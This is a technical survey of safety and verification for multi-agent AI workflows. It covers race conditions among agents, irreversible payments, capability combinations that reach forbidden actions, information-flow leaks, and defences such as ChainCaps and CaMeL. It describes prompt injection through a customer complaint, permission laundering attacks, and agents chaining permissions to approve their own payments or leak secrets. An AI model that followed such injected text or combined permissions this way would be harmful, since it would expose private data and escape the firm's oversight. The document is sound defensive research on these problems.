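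Preventing stale generation can take little extra computation. Besides the locks discussed earlier, Khan tested serializable snapshot isolation, which lets agents work without locks and rejects a result if something the agent read has changed. This used about 8% more tokens, the units of text that a model processes, on one workload and showed no clear increase on the others. When conflicts were frequent, each rejection required about one extra generation.

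Ordinary snapshot isolation missed 3% of sessions in a workload where agents handled support tickets. The system checked an agent's reads only when the agent wrote to the shared data, so an agent could pass on stale information undetected. One agent read an early version of a ticket and handed the task on without writing to that data, so the system never checked whether the ticket had changed.

### Lost updates in software that people use

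Khan reproduced a failure from deer-flow, an open-source agent application from ByteDance. Users could see a to-do list while the agent worked, but the list vanished when the run finished because a later step overwrote it with an empty value. deer-flow is built on the LangGraph framework, which by default keeps only the last value written to a field. In Khan's reproduction, two items disappeared without an error message, but both survived with a rule for merging updates.

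The repair then conflicted with another component that declared the same field with a different type. Each component's handling of the field was workable until they had to share it. The deer-flow developers had to choose between this conflict and the original bug until the components used the same definition.

The same loss occurred in Letta, which lets agents share blocks of memory. Six times, Khan asked four agents at once to add their next step to a shared plan. Other agents overwrote 18 of the 24 additions.

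Reordering can be harder to spot. A language model may request several tool calls in one turn, and LangGraph's standard component for running tools starts them all at once. Khan asked models to create a database, prepare it in three further steps, and then send live traffic to it. GPT-4o mini requested several calls in one turn in all 30 runs, and in 22 of them the calls took effect out of order. In some, the system sent live traffic to a database that didn't exist yet. The delays were simulated, so the rate is weak evidence of how often this happens in real use. The conversation log always listed the results in the intended order, so someone reading it would not have noticed the error. The problem went away when each call ran only after the previous one had finished.

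### Why locks suit slow agents badly

Database locks usually last for milliseconds, whereas an agent may work for minutes or hours. It also reads widely, for example listing everything on a cluster before changing one service. If it locks everything it reads until it finishes, it blocks many other agents. Two agents may also deadlock, each holding a lock that the other needs.

*CoAgent* compares ways of coordinating agents on the canary task:

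| Method | Time in seconds | Correct result? |
|---|---|---|
| One agent at a time | 50.2 | Yes |
| No coordination | 31.8 | No |
| Locks | 53.1 | Yes |
| Reject and restart on conflict | 63.7 | Yes |
| CoAgent | 32.8 | Yes |

With locks, the two agents deadlocked after about 16 seconds. The system cancelled the second agent's work and made it wait until the first had finished. With reject and restart, both agents worked freely. But the second agent had begun by surveying the whole cluster, so each of the first agent's three repairs changed something the second had read. The second agent had to discard about 32 seconds of work, although only the canary's version number was wrong.

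CoAgent relies on the language model to judge whether another agent's change affects its plan. Here, the model changed the canary's version number and kept the rest. The system also fixes the agents' serial order at the start and notifies each agent only of changes by agents before it. This prevents agents from undoing each other's work forever. Without a fixed order, if one agent had to set x to half of y and another had to set y to half of x, each change would give the other agent a reason to start again.

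Across ten tasks built to cause conflicts, CoAgent was 1.4 times as fast as running one agent at a time and used 1.15 times as many tokens. Locking was only 1.04 times as fast and averaged 0.81 deadlocks per trial. Rejecting and restarting was slower than running one agent at a time and used 1.83 times as many tokens. Khan reports lower overhead for a similar method, which is compatible with these results because Khan's figures come mostly from workloads with fewer rejections.

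CoAgent's guarantee depends on the language model's judgement. The proof assumes that a notified agent correctly recognizes which of its actions to repair, but in five of 100 trials the agent didn't. That error rate may be acceptable for the canary, but a firm shouldn't rely on notifications to enforce a spending limit. It could keep checking the budget and paying in one indivisible step, and use notifications for the model's other reasons for placing the order.

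All these methods also require information about what agents read. Mraz, Şerban and colleagues (2027), in *Tracking State Footprints*, found that plans for teams of coding agents often omit these dependencies. On one task, the researchers supplied a human-written plan. Agents working in parallel were about 40% faster than agents working in sequence, but they overwrote each other's changes and acted on outdated code. The researchers then gave the failed plan to a planner model, which identified the missing dependencies. With the improved plan, the parallel agents succeeded and were still 1.23 times as fast as those working in sequence. However, the planner found the dependencies only after the first attempt had failed, which is acceptable for unreleased code but not for a payment.

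### Payments and emails that nobody can take back

Rejecting an agent's work is safe if the system can discard its effects. A database can do this by keeping changes private until the transaction commits. But if the agent has sent an email, the recipient may already have read it, and if it has paid a supplier, the bank has moved the money. Khan therefore treats an update to the shared record as a single step that either happens completely or not at all, but doesn't assume this for emails and payments.

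Database researchers faced a related problem with long transactions that delayed everyone else. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting such a transaction into a sequence of shorter ones, called a saga. Other transactions can run between the steps. If the saga can't finish, the system runs compensating transactions to correct what the completed steps have done. For an order, compensation might mean cancelling the delivery, asking the supplier for a refund and returning the money to the budget.

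A saga as a whole may not be serializable, because other transactions can run between its steps. The argument at the start of this section therefore applies only to the individual steps, so every step and every compensating step must preserve the firm's rules by itself. The reservations described earlier meet this requirement, and so does returning an unused reservation to the budget.

Compensation can restore a balance, but it can't undo the violation of a safety property such as a daily spending limit. If the agent breaks the limit by paying out 110 in a day, the violation stands even if a supplier returns 50 that afternoon. A firm can therefore let an agent overspend and compensate later only if the rule concerns just the balance at the end of the day.

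Compensation may also come too late for others who have used the result. In a live test of Khan's causal cascade, one agent wrote a plan, a second acted on it, and a supervising agent could then withdraw the plan, which it did in 120 of 600 sessions. Cancelling only the plan always left the second agent's work in place, even though the plan behind it had been withdrawn. Khan's verified system also cancelled the dependent work, so none of it was left in place. This works for records that the system controls, but it can't undo an email to a customer, so the system would have to stop the second agent before it sent one.

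A system can undo some actions if it prepares for it. Before each change, a *CoAgent* tool saves what it needs to reverse it. For example, it copies a database before deleting it. The system marks emails and payments as unrecoverable and blocks them until every agent earlier in the serial order has finished. The agents lose some of the benefit of working in parallel, but only for these actions.

The firm can apply the same idea within a workflow by putting the irreversible step last. Purchasing would reserve the money, prepare the order, get the manager's approval, make its final checks and only then pay. If anything fails before the payment, the firm only has to release the reserved money.

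The agent may still not know whether the payment went through. Suppose it sends the bank an order to pay 50 and gets no reply. If the agent tries again, it may pay twice. Mraz and colleagues note that retrying is safe only for an idempotent operation, one that has the same effect however many times it runs. The bank could make the payment idempotent by giving each order a unique number and paying each number only once. If the firm instead assumes the payment failed and returns the 50 to the budget, Refunds may spend money that has already left the account.

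Peng and Wu suggest keeping the reserved money out of use until the firm knows what happened, but leave the design and testing of such a protocol to future work. Similarly, He and Yu warn against letting an agent store "order placed" in its memory before the order is confirmed, because later decisions may then rely on an order that doesn't exist.

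## Which system-wide rules can fail while every workflow obeys its own?

Even if the firm's agent always finishes one workflow before it starts another, it can still break the daily limit of 100. It could pay refunds of 60 in the morning and a supplier's bill of 50 in the afternoon, with each workflow staying within its own limit.

Neither workflow interferes with the other. The Refunds model tracks only its own total, r, and the Purchasing model tracks only its own total, s, so a payment by one workflow can't make a condition in the other's proof false. But the firm has proved nothing about the combined total, r + s.

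### From local rules to a global one

Let G₁, …, Gₙ be the sets of traces that satisfy each workflow's specification, and W the set that satisfies the system-wide rule. The specifications guarantee the rule exactly when

G₁ ∩ … ∩ Gₙ ⊆ W,

which means that no trace satisfies all the specifications and still breaks the rule. Logicians say that the specifications together entail the rule. The firm has to prove this separately, however thoroughly it has verified the individual workflows. Here it would have to show that r ≤ 60 and s ≤ 50 imply r + s ≤ 100, and the values 60 and 50 refute that. If the firm lowers Purchasing's limit to 40 and verifies Purchasing again, the entailment follows by addition.

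Such a proof is usually short because it compares only the workflows' rules, not how they work internally. But it has to cover every workflow that can pay, including those whose specifications don't mention money. If Reporting had access to a payment tool, a specification about customer records would let it pay any amount, and no limits on r and s would bound the total. The firm would need a further rule that Reporting pays nothing. The total must also be checked again whenever a workflow is added. With limits of 60 and 40 already in place, a travel workflow that may spend 10 a day could push the total over the daily limit.

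The same arithmetic applies to any total that several workflows add to. If three workflows are each allowed to send a customer two emails a week, the customer could get six. Approval thresholds can fail in a similar way. Suppose a manager must approve whenever the firm pays one business more than 40 in a day, but each workflow counts only its own payments. A business that is both a customer and a supplier can then receive 30 from Refunds and 30 from Purchasing without anyone approving the 60.

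A failed entailment doesn't prove that the agent will break the rule. Purchasing may never need more than 30 in a day, in which case the firm can verify that tighter limit and the entailment will hold. Otherwise, the firm can have the workflows draw on the shared budget described earlier, where every workflow's proof includes the rule about the total.

### Permissions that are harmless apart

Other system-wide rules can fail even though they don't involve a total. Suppose Reporting may correct suppliers' records, including their bank details, but can't move money, while Purchasing may pay any supplier, but only at the account on record. An agent with both permissions can enter any account in the records and then pay it.

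*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives a general model of such combinations. A capability is anything a system can do, such as querying a database or sending a payment. A rule (S, T) means that a system with all the capabilities in the set S also gains those in the set T. If any capability in S is missing, the rule has no effect. Together, the capabilities and rules form a directed hypergraph, which is like a diagram of arrows except that one arrow can start from several points at once.

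The closure of a set of capabilities A, written cl(A), contains every capability a system starting with A can reach. To compute it, one starts with A and keeps adding the outputs of every rule whose inputs are all present, until nothing new appears. If F is the set of forbidden capabilities, A is safe when cl(A) contains no member of F.

Spera's main theorem is that two safe sets can have an unsafe union, and its proof needs only three capabilities. Let u₁ be editing suppliers' bank details, u₂ paying suppliers on record, and f paying an arbitrary account, which the firm forbids. The only rule is {u₁, u₂} → {f}. Then

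cl({u₁}) = {u₁}

cl({u₂}) = {u₂}

cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}.

Safe sets can combine unsafely only if some rule has at least two inputs. If every rule had just one, anything reachable from two sets together would be reachable from one of them alone.

The earlier result that safety properties combine with no extra proof applies only when each guarantee holds on every trace of the whole agent. Here each check covers an agent with only one workflow's permissions, which amounts to an unstated rely condition. An agent that runs all the firm's workflows has all their permissions, so the condition is false from the start.

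### Computing what an agent can reach

The rules can form chains, and then a dangerous combination may involve more than two workflows. Suppose Reporting can read a shared mailbox, Refunds can reset passwords for people who are locked out, and Purchasing can propose payments for a manager to approve. The manager's own reset links happen to go to the shared mailbox. The firm writes two rules:

- Reading the mailbox and resetting passwords together allow the agent to log in as the manager.
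- Logging in as the manager and proposing payments together allow the agent to approve its own payments, which is the one thing the firm has forbidden.

Spera's algorithm gives each rule a counter, which starts at the number of inputs the rule needs, here 2 for both. It then goes through the agent's capabilities one at a time and, for each one, lowers the counter of every rule that uses it by 1. The mailbox and the password resets bring the first counter to 0, so the algorithm adds the manager's login to the capabilities it has yet to process. Proposing payments lowers the second counter to 1, and the manager's login lowers it to 0. The agent can therefore reach the forbidden capability, and the sequence of rules that fired shows how.

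Any two of these workflows pass the check, but all three together fail it. The firm therefore has to run the check on everything the agent can do, not just on pairs of workflows. The check is fast, since its running time grows in proportion to n + mk for n capabilities and m rules of at most k inputs each.

A set of capabilities is minimally unsafe if it is unsafe but removing any one member makes it safe. The mailbox, the password resets and the payment proposals form such a set. Spera proves that a group of agents, each safe alone, is unsafe together exactly when their pooled capabilities contain a minimally unsafe set. Spera suggests listing all these sets in advance and checking each new group against the list. But if a forbidden outcome needs 20 ingredients and either of two tools can supply each one, the list would contain over a million sets. Computing the closure of the pooled capabilities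 gives the same answer without a list.

Spera also proves that deciding whether an agent can reach a particular capability is P-complete, so dividing the work among many processors is unlikely to speed it up much. Spera states that deciding whether a given set is minimally unsafe is coNP-complete, which would almost certainly rule out a fast method. This can't be right unless P = NP, which most experts believe is false, because one can check the definition quickly by computing the closure of the whole set and then the closure with each member left out in turn. For a set of three, that takes four runs.

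The model leaves out some of what the firm needs. *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026) shows that the model is equivalent to a small fragment of Datalog, a database query language, and can't count or do arithmetic, so it can't express the rule r + s ≤ 100. Capabilities in the model also last forever, so it can't represent a permission that the agent uses up or that the firm withdraws. This limitation is at least cautious, since the check may flag combinations that never exist at the same time. A missing rule is more dangerous, because the check will pass all three workflows if nobody has noticed where the manager's reset links go.

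### How often do combinations matter?

Spera looked for rules with several inputs in 900 records of agents using multiple tools, taken from two public benchmarks, ToolBench and TaskBench. Such rules appeared in 42.6% of the records (47.4% in ToolBench and 36.5% in TaskBench). Spera identified them in ToolBench with an automatic method and had two people label a tenth of the records by hand. Their labels agreed well, but the same team processed both datasets, and tests on two more benchmarks were still pending.

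This shows that the structure the theorem depends on is common, but it doesn't measure danger. Most useful work combines inputs. In the same paper's example, an agent needs both a price and a visa check before it can book a flight. The study didn't mark any outcome as forbidden, so its figures can't show how many of the combinations were harmful. Spera says the figures are not evidence of any actual safety incident.

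In runs where tools returned their results at different times, a planner that followed a conventional workflow started 38.2% of multi-input steps before all their inputs were ready, which is an ordering error. In the Datalog paper, Spera describes these cases as safe sets that combined to reach something forbidden, and attributes the 42.6% to sessions in a telecom deployment, but neither description matches the original study.

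Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *When Safe Skills Collide*. They collected 1,520 skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that users add to coding assistants, from a public registry called ClawHub. They scanned these for ten risky combinations of capabilities, such as reading files and sending data over the network. More than half the skills matched a combination on their own. The other 651 formed 211,575 pairs, and 22.25% of these pairs matched at least one combination when the two skills were considered together.

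The scanner is deliberately broad, so a match may be harmless. Two language models and then a human reviewer examined 200 of the matches. Wang and colleagues estimate from this sample that 18.2% of all matches were real risks (95% confidence interval 11.3% to 27.4%). About 4% of all pairs would be risky under a further assumption about pairs that match several combinations. Checking the skills one at a time would have missed all of these risky pairs.

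An agent won't necessarily use a dangerous combination that its skills make possible. Wang and colleagues gave models skills that let them download and run a program, then directly asked them to do so. Claude Haiku 4.5 complied at least in part in all 39 trials and did both steps in 36. Claude Opus 4.7 stopped after the download, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused. When the researchers varied the skills but kept the request the same, compliance was highest with no skills installed. Whether a model used the combination depended on its own tendencies. A proof that must hold whatever the AI requests, like Moon and Varshney's, has to cover everything the skills make possible, including actions a particular model would refuse to take.

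### An old result in a new setting

To Spera's knowledge, the theorem is the first formal proof that safety fails to compose when capabilities depend on each other jointly. But Spera concedes that the mathematics is old. Logicians have known since the 1970s that rules with several conditions behave this way, and security researchers have for decades studied attackers who combine permissions. According to Wang and colleagues, one earlier project checked 13 million pairs of Android apps for risky communication. Spera's contribution is to apply the idea to agents and build an audit around it.

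Anyone can check the three-capability proof in a minute, so its correctness doesn't depend on who wrote it. The claims about its importance need more care, because Spera has a provisional patent on the methods and works for Minerva CQ, a vendor of customer-service AI. *From Workflow Automation to Capability Closure* (Spera, 2026) projects that the approach would be worth $20.7 million a year to a telecom company, without any measurements from real use. Spera also concludes that validating components one by one and then combining them gives no formal guarantee that the whole is safe. That is true if a firm does nothing more, but it does have a guarantee if it also proves the entailment and checks for interference.

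*Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) describes a system that applies policies to whole chains of tool calls, because two calls may each be allowed on their own but break a rule together.

In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) argues that the usual advice to give each program only the permissions its task requires is not enough for agents. An agent may have no access to sensitive data but still be able to approve someone else's access, and a review of its own access can miss this power. Parisel draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write something the second reads, or if the two can communicate, provided that their permissions span more of the company than a threshold the company sets. The company treats connected agents as a possible coalition and examines what they could do together. The result is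 a list of permissions to investigate, since the agents may never have used the connections between them.

### Dividing a job between several people

Businesses faced dangerous combinations of permissions long before AI. For example, an employee who could both edit a supplier's bank details and pay the supplier could steal. The traditional remedy is separation of duty, which divides a sensitive job so that nobody can commit fraud alone. Bertino, Ferrari and Atluri (1999), in *The Specification and Enforcement of Authorization Constraints in Workflow Management Systems*, showed how software could enforce it. In their example of a tax refund, one clerk prepares a check, two managers each decide whether to approve it, a third manager collects the decisions, and a second clerk issues or voids the check.

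Software can test some of these constraints before anyone starts work. If the office has only one manager, the two approvals can't come from different people, so no refund can go through. Other constraints depend on what happens during the work, such as a rule that someone who has abandoned the same task more than four times may not attempt it again. Bertino and colleagues also designed a planner that assigns people to tasks so that all the constraints can hold, and revises its plan if something goes wrong.

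The firm could adopt the rule that whoever changes a supplier's bank details may not pay that supplier. Its agent could still run both Reporting and Purchasing, as long as someone else paid the suppliers whose details it had changed. A second agent with its own login could make those payments. But if both agents run on the same model, a malicious document that fools one may well fool the other, so they offer less protection than two people would.

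Constraints like these apply within a single run of a workflow. A clerk may prepare some checks and issue others, but may not issue a check he or she prepared. Two clerks who want to cheat can therefore take turns, each issuing what the other has prepared, and every refund will satisfy the rule about clerks. Catching them requires a constraint across runs, such as a limit of three refunds a week handled by the same two clerks. But in an office with only two clerks, that limit would block the fourth refund of the week.

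Researchers on business processes call these instance-spanning constraints. *Classification and Formalization of Instance-Spanning Constraints in Process-driven Applications* explains that separate runs can't be treated as independent because they share people, computers and physical resources, and that existing systems only partly supported such constraints. These constraints can also link different kinds of process. In an example from *Defining Instance Spanning Constraint Patterns for Business Processes Based on Proclets*, a hospital models two treatments separately, but the drugs interact and harm a patient who receives both. Each treatment may be correct by its own rules, just as each of the firm's payments was within its own limit.

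### Permissions that depend on the past

Separation of duty can be wasteful if it fixes in advance who may do what. Brewer and Nash's *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989) formalized a more flexible rule from the financial industry, where an analyst may not see the confidential files of two competitors. The policy sorts companies into groups of competitors and lets a new analyst open any file. After that, the analyst may open a file only if it belongs to a company whose files they have already opened, or to a group in which they haven't opened any. An analyst who starts with Oil Company A can still open Bank A's files but not Oil Company B's, while another analyst may choose Oil Company B instead.

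To enforce this, the system has to keep a history of who has opened what. The firm's rule about bank details requires a similar history, since the agent loses the right to pay a supplier as soon as it edits that supplier's record. Spera's model, in which an agent never loses a capability, would classify this agent as unsafe even though the rule prevents the fraud.

Brewer and Nash point out that the system has to keep a single history for each user. If it kept a separate history for each program a user ran, an analyst could open Oil Company A's files in one program and Oil Company B's in another. An agent with a separate monitor for each workflow has the same loophole. Because the agent changed the supplier's bank details in Reporting, Purchasing's monitor would find no change in Purchasing's history and would allow the payment.

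The policy also determines how many analysts a company needs. If its clients include five competing car makers, it needs at least five analysts. Five may be too few, because if all five open Oil Company A's files, none can work for Oil Company B. A firm can start a new agent more easily than it can hire an analyst, but the new agent has a clean history only if it can't read what earlier agents have learned.

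Brewer and Nash describe the same difficulty with people. One analyst might copy information about Oil Company A into Bank A's files, where a colleague who works for Oil Company B could read it. Brewer and Nash restrict writing to prevent this. Kessler (1992), in *On the Chinese Wall Model*, objects that this rule limits users severely, since each can get write access to only one object, and only early on. In Kessler's version, the system instead adds walls as information spreads.

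## Can workflows that each keep a secret leak it together?

Rules about who may open a file don't cover everything an outsider can infer. Suppose Reporting reads customer complaints, which the firm's suppliers must not learn about, and Purchasing emails those suppliers every week. Noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer defined in 1982, is a strict form of the requirement that the complaints stay secret. Under it, secret inputs must not affect what an outsider observes. It is unrelated to Owicki and Gries's interference freedom, despite the similar name.

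*Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996) describes the test for a system whose inputs fully determine its outputs. Deleting the secret inputs from any sequence and running the system again must not change the outputs that the outsider sees. For the firm, a week with complaints and the same week without them must produce identical emails to suppliers.

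### A rule about pairs of runs

Nobody can tell from one run whether an agent satisfies noninterference. An email that orders 40 kettles leaks information about the complaints if different complaints would have changed the number, and otherwise leaks nothing. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) therefore treats noninterference as a condition on all of a system's possible runs, or traces, taken together. A property is a set of traces, while a hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, one set for each system that the policy allows.

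As a result, the argument that lets safety properties combine without extra proof doesn't apply. Removing traces is harmless for safety properties, but here it can create a leak. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a system that arbitrarily outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit. Its output can be 0 or 1 whatever the secret is. A system that always outputs the secret bit has a subset of those traces, but it reveals the secret every time.

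A monitor can make an agent leak a secret. Suppose the agent may or may not email a supplier on Monday, regardless of any complaints. The firm then adds a monitor that blocks the email if any complaint names that supplier. The monitor only removes traces, but a supplier who receives an email now knows that no complaint names them.

Two rules can also together leak a secret that neither leaks alone. Suppose one rule requires the code at the foot of each supplier email to match a code in the firm's internal ledger, and another requires the ledger's code to be 1 if a complaint is open and 0 if not. An agent that obeys both rules tells every supplier whether a complaint is open. Under the matching rule alone, the shared code could be either value regardless of complaints, and the ledger rule alone doesn't restrict the email's code. *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (McLean, 1994)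 shows that intersecting two sets of traces preserves such confidentiality conditions only under restrictive assumptions.

The firm can still prove some forms of noninterference with ordinary methods by verifying two copies of the system at once. Both copies receive the same public inputs but different secrets, and the invariant is that their public outputs have been equal so far. Clarkson and Schneider prove that a similar reduction works for any condition whose violations always show up in at most k finite traces. The firm runs k copies side by side and proves a safety property of the combination.

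This covers systems whose public behaviour must look deterministic to an outsider, where removing traces is harmless. It doesn't cover weaker conditions that let public behaviour vary as long as the secret doesn't affect which outputs are possible. Showing that a system violates one of these weaker conditions requires showing that a trace is missing, which no finite number of observed runs can do.

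### Two publications that add up to a secret

Suppose the secret is the four-bit number 1011. One workflow publishes a random key, 0110. Another publishes the secret combined with that key by exclusive or, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match:

1011 ⊕ 0110 = 1101.

Nobody can learn anything about the secret from the key alone, because the firm chose the key at random. The same is true of the number 1101, because each of the 16 possible secrets would have produced it with exactly one key (0000 with the key 1101, for instance), and all the keys were equally likely. But anyone who has both publications can compute 1101 ⊕ 0110 and get the secret, 1011.

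The Owicki-Gries method would detect no problem here, since neither workflow changes anything that the other's proof mentions. The encrypting workflow depends on no outsider learning the key, and a rely condition that others leave the key *unchanged* doesn't guarantee that.

The firm can make this assumption explicit by modelling the key as an input to the encrypting workflow. The test then holds the key fixed while the secret varies, and the output varies with the secret, so the workflow fails even before it is combined with another. It passes only if the key counts as the workflow's private randomness, and the firm should count it that way only if no other workflow can read the key.

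Clarkson and Schneider discuss a larger version, in which a system splits a secret into k shares and must never output all of them across its runs. If each run outputs one share, someone has to compare k runs to detect a violation. Ordinary business figures can combine in the same way, though less cleanly. If one workflow publishes that ten customers received refunds totalling 430, and another publishes a total of 390 for nine of them, anyone who sees both can work out that the tenth received 40.

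### Which conditions survive a connection

The question first mattered for military computers that held information at several levels of secrecy. In *Specifications for Multi-Level Security and a Hook-Up Property* (1987) and *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (1988), McCullough found that some plausible confidentiality conditions can hold for each system separately but fail when the systems are connected.

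One of these is deducibility security, which suits systems that behave partly at random. It requires that nothing an outsider sees lets them rule out any sequence of secret inputs. Brackin, McCullough and colleagues give a counterexample with two programs. Program A exchanges secret messages for a while, then publicly outputs "stop", followed by "odd" or "even" according to the total number of secret messages it has sent and received. An outsider who sees "odd" learns nothing about the incoming messages, because A can send messages of its own at any time and may have sent an odd or even number of them. Program B works the same way, except that it stops when it receives "stop" from elsewhere.

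When the programs are connected so that each receives the other's secret messages and B receives A's "stop", both count every message between them. If no secret message arrives from outside the pair, they must output the same word. So when one outputs "odd" and the other "even", the outsider knows that a secret message came in.

*On the Composition of Secure Systems* (Mantel, 2002) helps explain what goes wrong. To prove that an outsider can't detect a secret message, one deletes the message from a trace, then repairs the trace by changing only hidden events until the public part is the same as before. Program A can repair its count by sending one extra message. But once the programs are connected, that message reaches B and upsets B's count, and any message B sends to repair its own count upsets A's. Mantel's main lemma gives conditions under which repairs to separate programs can be combined.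 This is easiest when neither program's repairs affect the other. If only one program is affected, it has to tolerate extra secret inputs, and if both are, further conditions apply.

McCullough's alternative, restrictiveness, rules out programs like B. It requires that a secret input arriving just before a public one not change the public behaviour that follows. Program B fails because one more secret message just before "stop" changes the word it outputs. Brackin and colleagues prove that connecting restrictive programs produces a restrictive system.

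Whether systems leak together also depends on how they are connected. McLean compares systems that run side by side, systems in a chain, where one feeds the next, and systems with feedback. If every system satisfies the same one of the confidentiality conditions McLean studies, the combined system also satisfies it when the parts run side by side or in a chain, but several of the conditions fail under feedback. McLean identifies feedback as the cause of the failure in another of McCullough's examples.

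That example has two components that handle secret tasks. When a component has no task pending, it outputs "nothing to cancel" half the time. On its own, a component that works fast enough never has a task pending, so its output reveals nothing. But when the two are connected in a loop, any secret task must be in one of them, so they can't both output the phrase. Without a secret task, they both do so a quarter of the time. A malicious program can therefore send an outsider roughly a sixth of a bit per output by either flooding the loop with tasks or leaving it idle.

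McLean proposes a condition called separability, which also holds under feedback. It requires every possible secret history to be compatible with every possible public one. The drawback is that public events can't influence secret ones, so the firm's agent couldn't copy a supplier's emails into a confidential log. A firm that needs such a log could instead avoid feedback by letting Reporting read Purchasing's files but not letting Purchasing read Reporting's.

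Mantel also points out that components that handle no secrets, or produce nothing an outsider can see, satisfy most of these conditions without any proof. If Purchasing never handles complaints and Reporting never contacts outsiders, the firm has little to verify unless information can pass from Reporting to Purchasing.

### A leak that passes every permission check

Suppose Reporting writes a summary of the week's complaints to a shared folder, and Purchasing later attaches the folder's contents to an email asking a supplier for a quote. Reporting is allowed to read complaints and write to the folder, and Purchasing is allowed to read the folder and email suppliers, so every permission check passes even though the supplier receives the summary of complaints.

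*ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls this permission laundering. In its example, an agent combines a salary spreadsheet with public industry figures, summarizes them and emails the summary to a distribution list.

Such leaks don't require an attacker. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, describe a calendar agent that moves a work meeting because it clashes with the user's medical appointment, then emails the user's colleagues about the change and mentions what the appointment is for. Doshi and colleagues propose that information derived from private data should inherit the same privacy limits or stricter ones. They modelled the agent's tools in Alloy, a program that searches every execution up to a fixed length. Alloy quickly found leaks in the model without these policies and none in the model with them. The search covers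 only the modelled tools and executions within the length limit, so it is weaker evidence than a proof by invariant.

### Permissions that travel with the data

ChainCaps implements a similar idea while the agent runs. It is a proxy that sits between the agent and its tools and attaches to every value a list of the destinations that the value may still reach. Each source, such as a database or a folder, has a starting list. If tool t produces y from the values x₁, …, xₖ, then

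B(y) = Pass(t) ∩ B(x₁) ∩ … ∩ B(xₖ),

where B(x) is the list for x and Pass(t) is the longest list that the tool's output may have. When the agent wants to send something, the proxy checks that the destination is on the list of every value that contributed to it.

The table shows how the firm's data moves under these rules, assuming the tools add no limits of their own and the agent does everything in one session.

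| Value | Made from | Permitted destinations |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | customer records | folder, staff |
| Order history | purchasing records | folder, staff, suppliers |
| Summary | complaints and order history | folder, staff |
| Email to a supplier | summary and order history | folder, staff |

The agent may save the summary in the folder, but the proxy blocks the email because suppliers are not on the summary's list. Jiang and colleagues prove that, in a chain of any length, a call can go ahead only if its destination was on the starting list of every source that contributed, unless somebody grants an exception. The proof is short because intersecting lists never adds anything to them. The theorem applies to each trace separately, which is why it holds under composition so much better than noninterference does.

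The proxy can't see which parts of a language model's context influenced an email, so ChainCaps also keeps a list for the whole context and shortens it whenever the model reads something restricted. After reading the complaints, the agent can't email a supplier about anything. FIDES, as *SPA* (2026) describes it, likewise gives the planner's context a combined label for everything the planner has seen. The principle is much older than language models. Brackin and colleagues show that an untrusted program can't leak secrets if it receives nothing above its own secrecy level and sends nothing below it.

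This caution also blocks harmless work, so ChainCaps can clear the context's list when one task ends and another begins. On a set of difficult but harmless scenarios, clearing the list cut the share that ChainCaps blocked from 45% to 20%.

For the firm, though, the leak occurs at the boundary between tasks. When the agent starts Purchasing with a cleared list and opens the summary, the file counts as a new value from the folder and gets the folder's starting list. If that list includes suppliers, the email goes out. The firm could leave suppliers off the folder's list, but then Purchasing couldn't send them harmless files from the same folder. It would be better to store each file's list with the file, so that the restriction still applies when the workflow changes.

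Jiang and colleagues tested ChainCaps on 56 attacks and 26 harmless tasks, with five models and three runs of each. It reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from between 25% and 68%, depending on the model, to between 0% and 4.8%, and the agents still completed at least 96% of the harmless tasks. The tasks focus on dangerous combinations of tools, so the figures don't show how often ordinary agents leak. Most of the attacks that still worked used routes the proxy couldn't fully monitor, such as writing a script to run later.

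The tool descriptions made a much larger difference. In a separate test, ChainCaps blocked 100% of attacks when experts wrote the starting lists and tool limits, 90.9% when the writers followed a checklist, and 27.3% when the descriptions were naive. With naive descriptions, it also blocked half of the harmless tasks. A firm that connects a new tool without careful review can therefore lose most of the protection, even though the theorem still holds.

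### What an agent reveals by its choices

The theorem covers only explicit flows, in which data passes visibly from one tool call to another. Jiang and colleagues exclude implicit flows through the model's hidden state. Suppose Purchasing orders from a supplier every Monday, and one week the agent reads the complaints and decides not to order. No data reaches the supplier, so the proxy has nothing to check, but the supplier can guess that something is wrong. The proxy can cause the same problem by blocking an email, because a supplier who usually gets one may notice. Noninterference forbids both leaks.

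Someone at the firm has to decide whether a missing order would reveal anything important. If it would, the firm could use a fixed program that never reads complaints to place its regular orders, and use the agent for other work.

### Tracking data within one plan

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, controls data flows inside a single task and protects the task from hostile text. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL divides the work between two language models. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in restricted Python. A quarantined model reads untrusted material, such as emails, and extracts the information the plan requires, but it can't call tools. An interpreter runs the plan.

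If a customer's complaint contains the words "forward this file to my address", it may mislead the quarantined model, but the model can only return a wrong value, not add a step to the plan. To limit the harm a wrong value can do, the interpreter tags every value with its sources and the people who may read it. A policy for each tool checks these tags before the tool runs. If one plan both summarizes complaints and emails a supplier, the policy can block sending the summary to the supplier, who isn't permitted to read it.

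CaMeL and ChainCaps would both stop the leak within one task. CaMeL offers stronger protection against hostile instructions because untrusted text never reaches the planning model. ChainCaps works with existing agents and tools unchanged and applies one rule to all data, whereas CaMeL's policies are separate pieces of code for different tools. *SPA* warns that with such rich policies, the guarantee depends on every author writing a correct and complete policy.

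According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), CaMeL's plan language also makes strong guarantees about information flow difficult, because it inherits features of Python such as errors that change which steps a program runs. If an unusual complaint caused an error that ended the plan before its weekly email to a supplier, the missing email would again reveal something about the complaint to the supplier.

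Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole plan before it runs. Their system translates the plan into a finite-state machine and tests it against rules about the order of steps and where data came from, such as a ban on messaging a recipient whose address came from an untrusted source. If a plan fails, the model gets a description of the failing path and can try to repair the plan. The check may reject safe plans because it treats a loop as though it could run any number of times.

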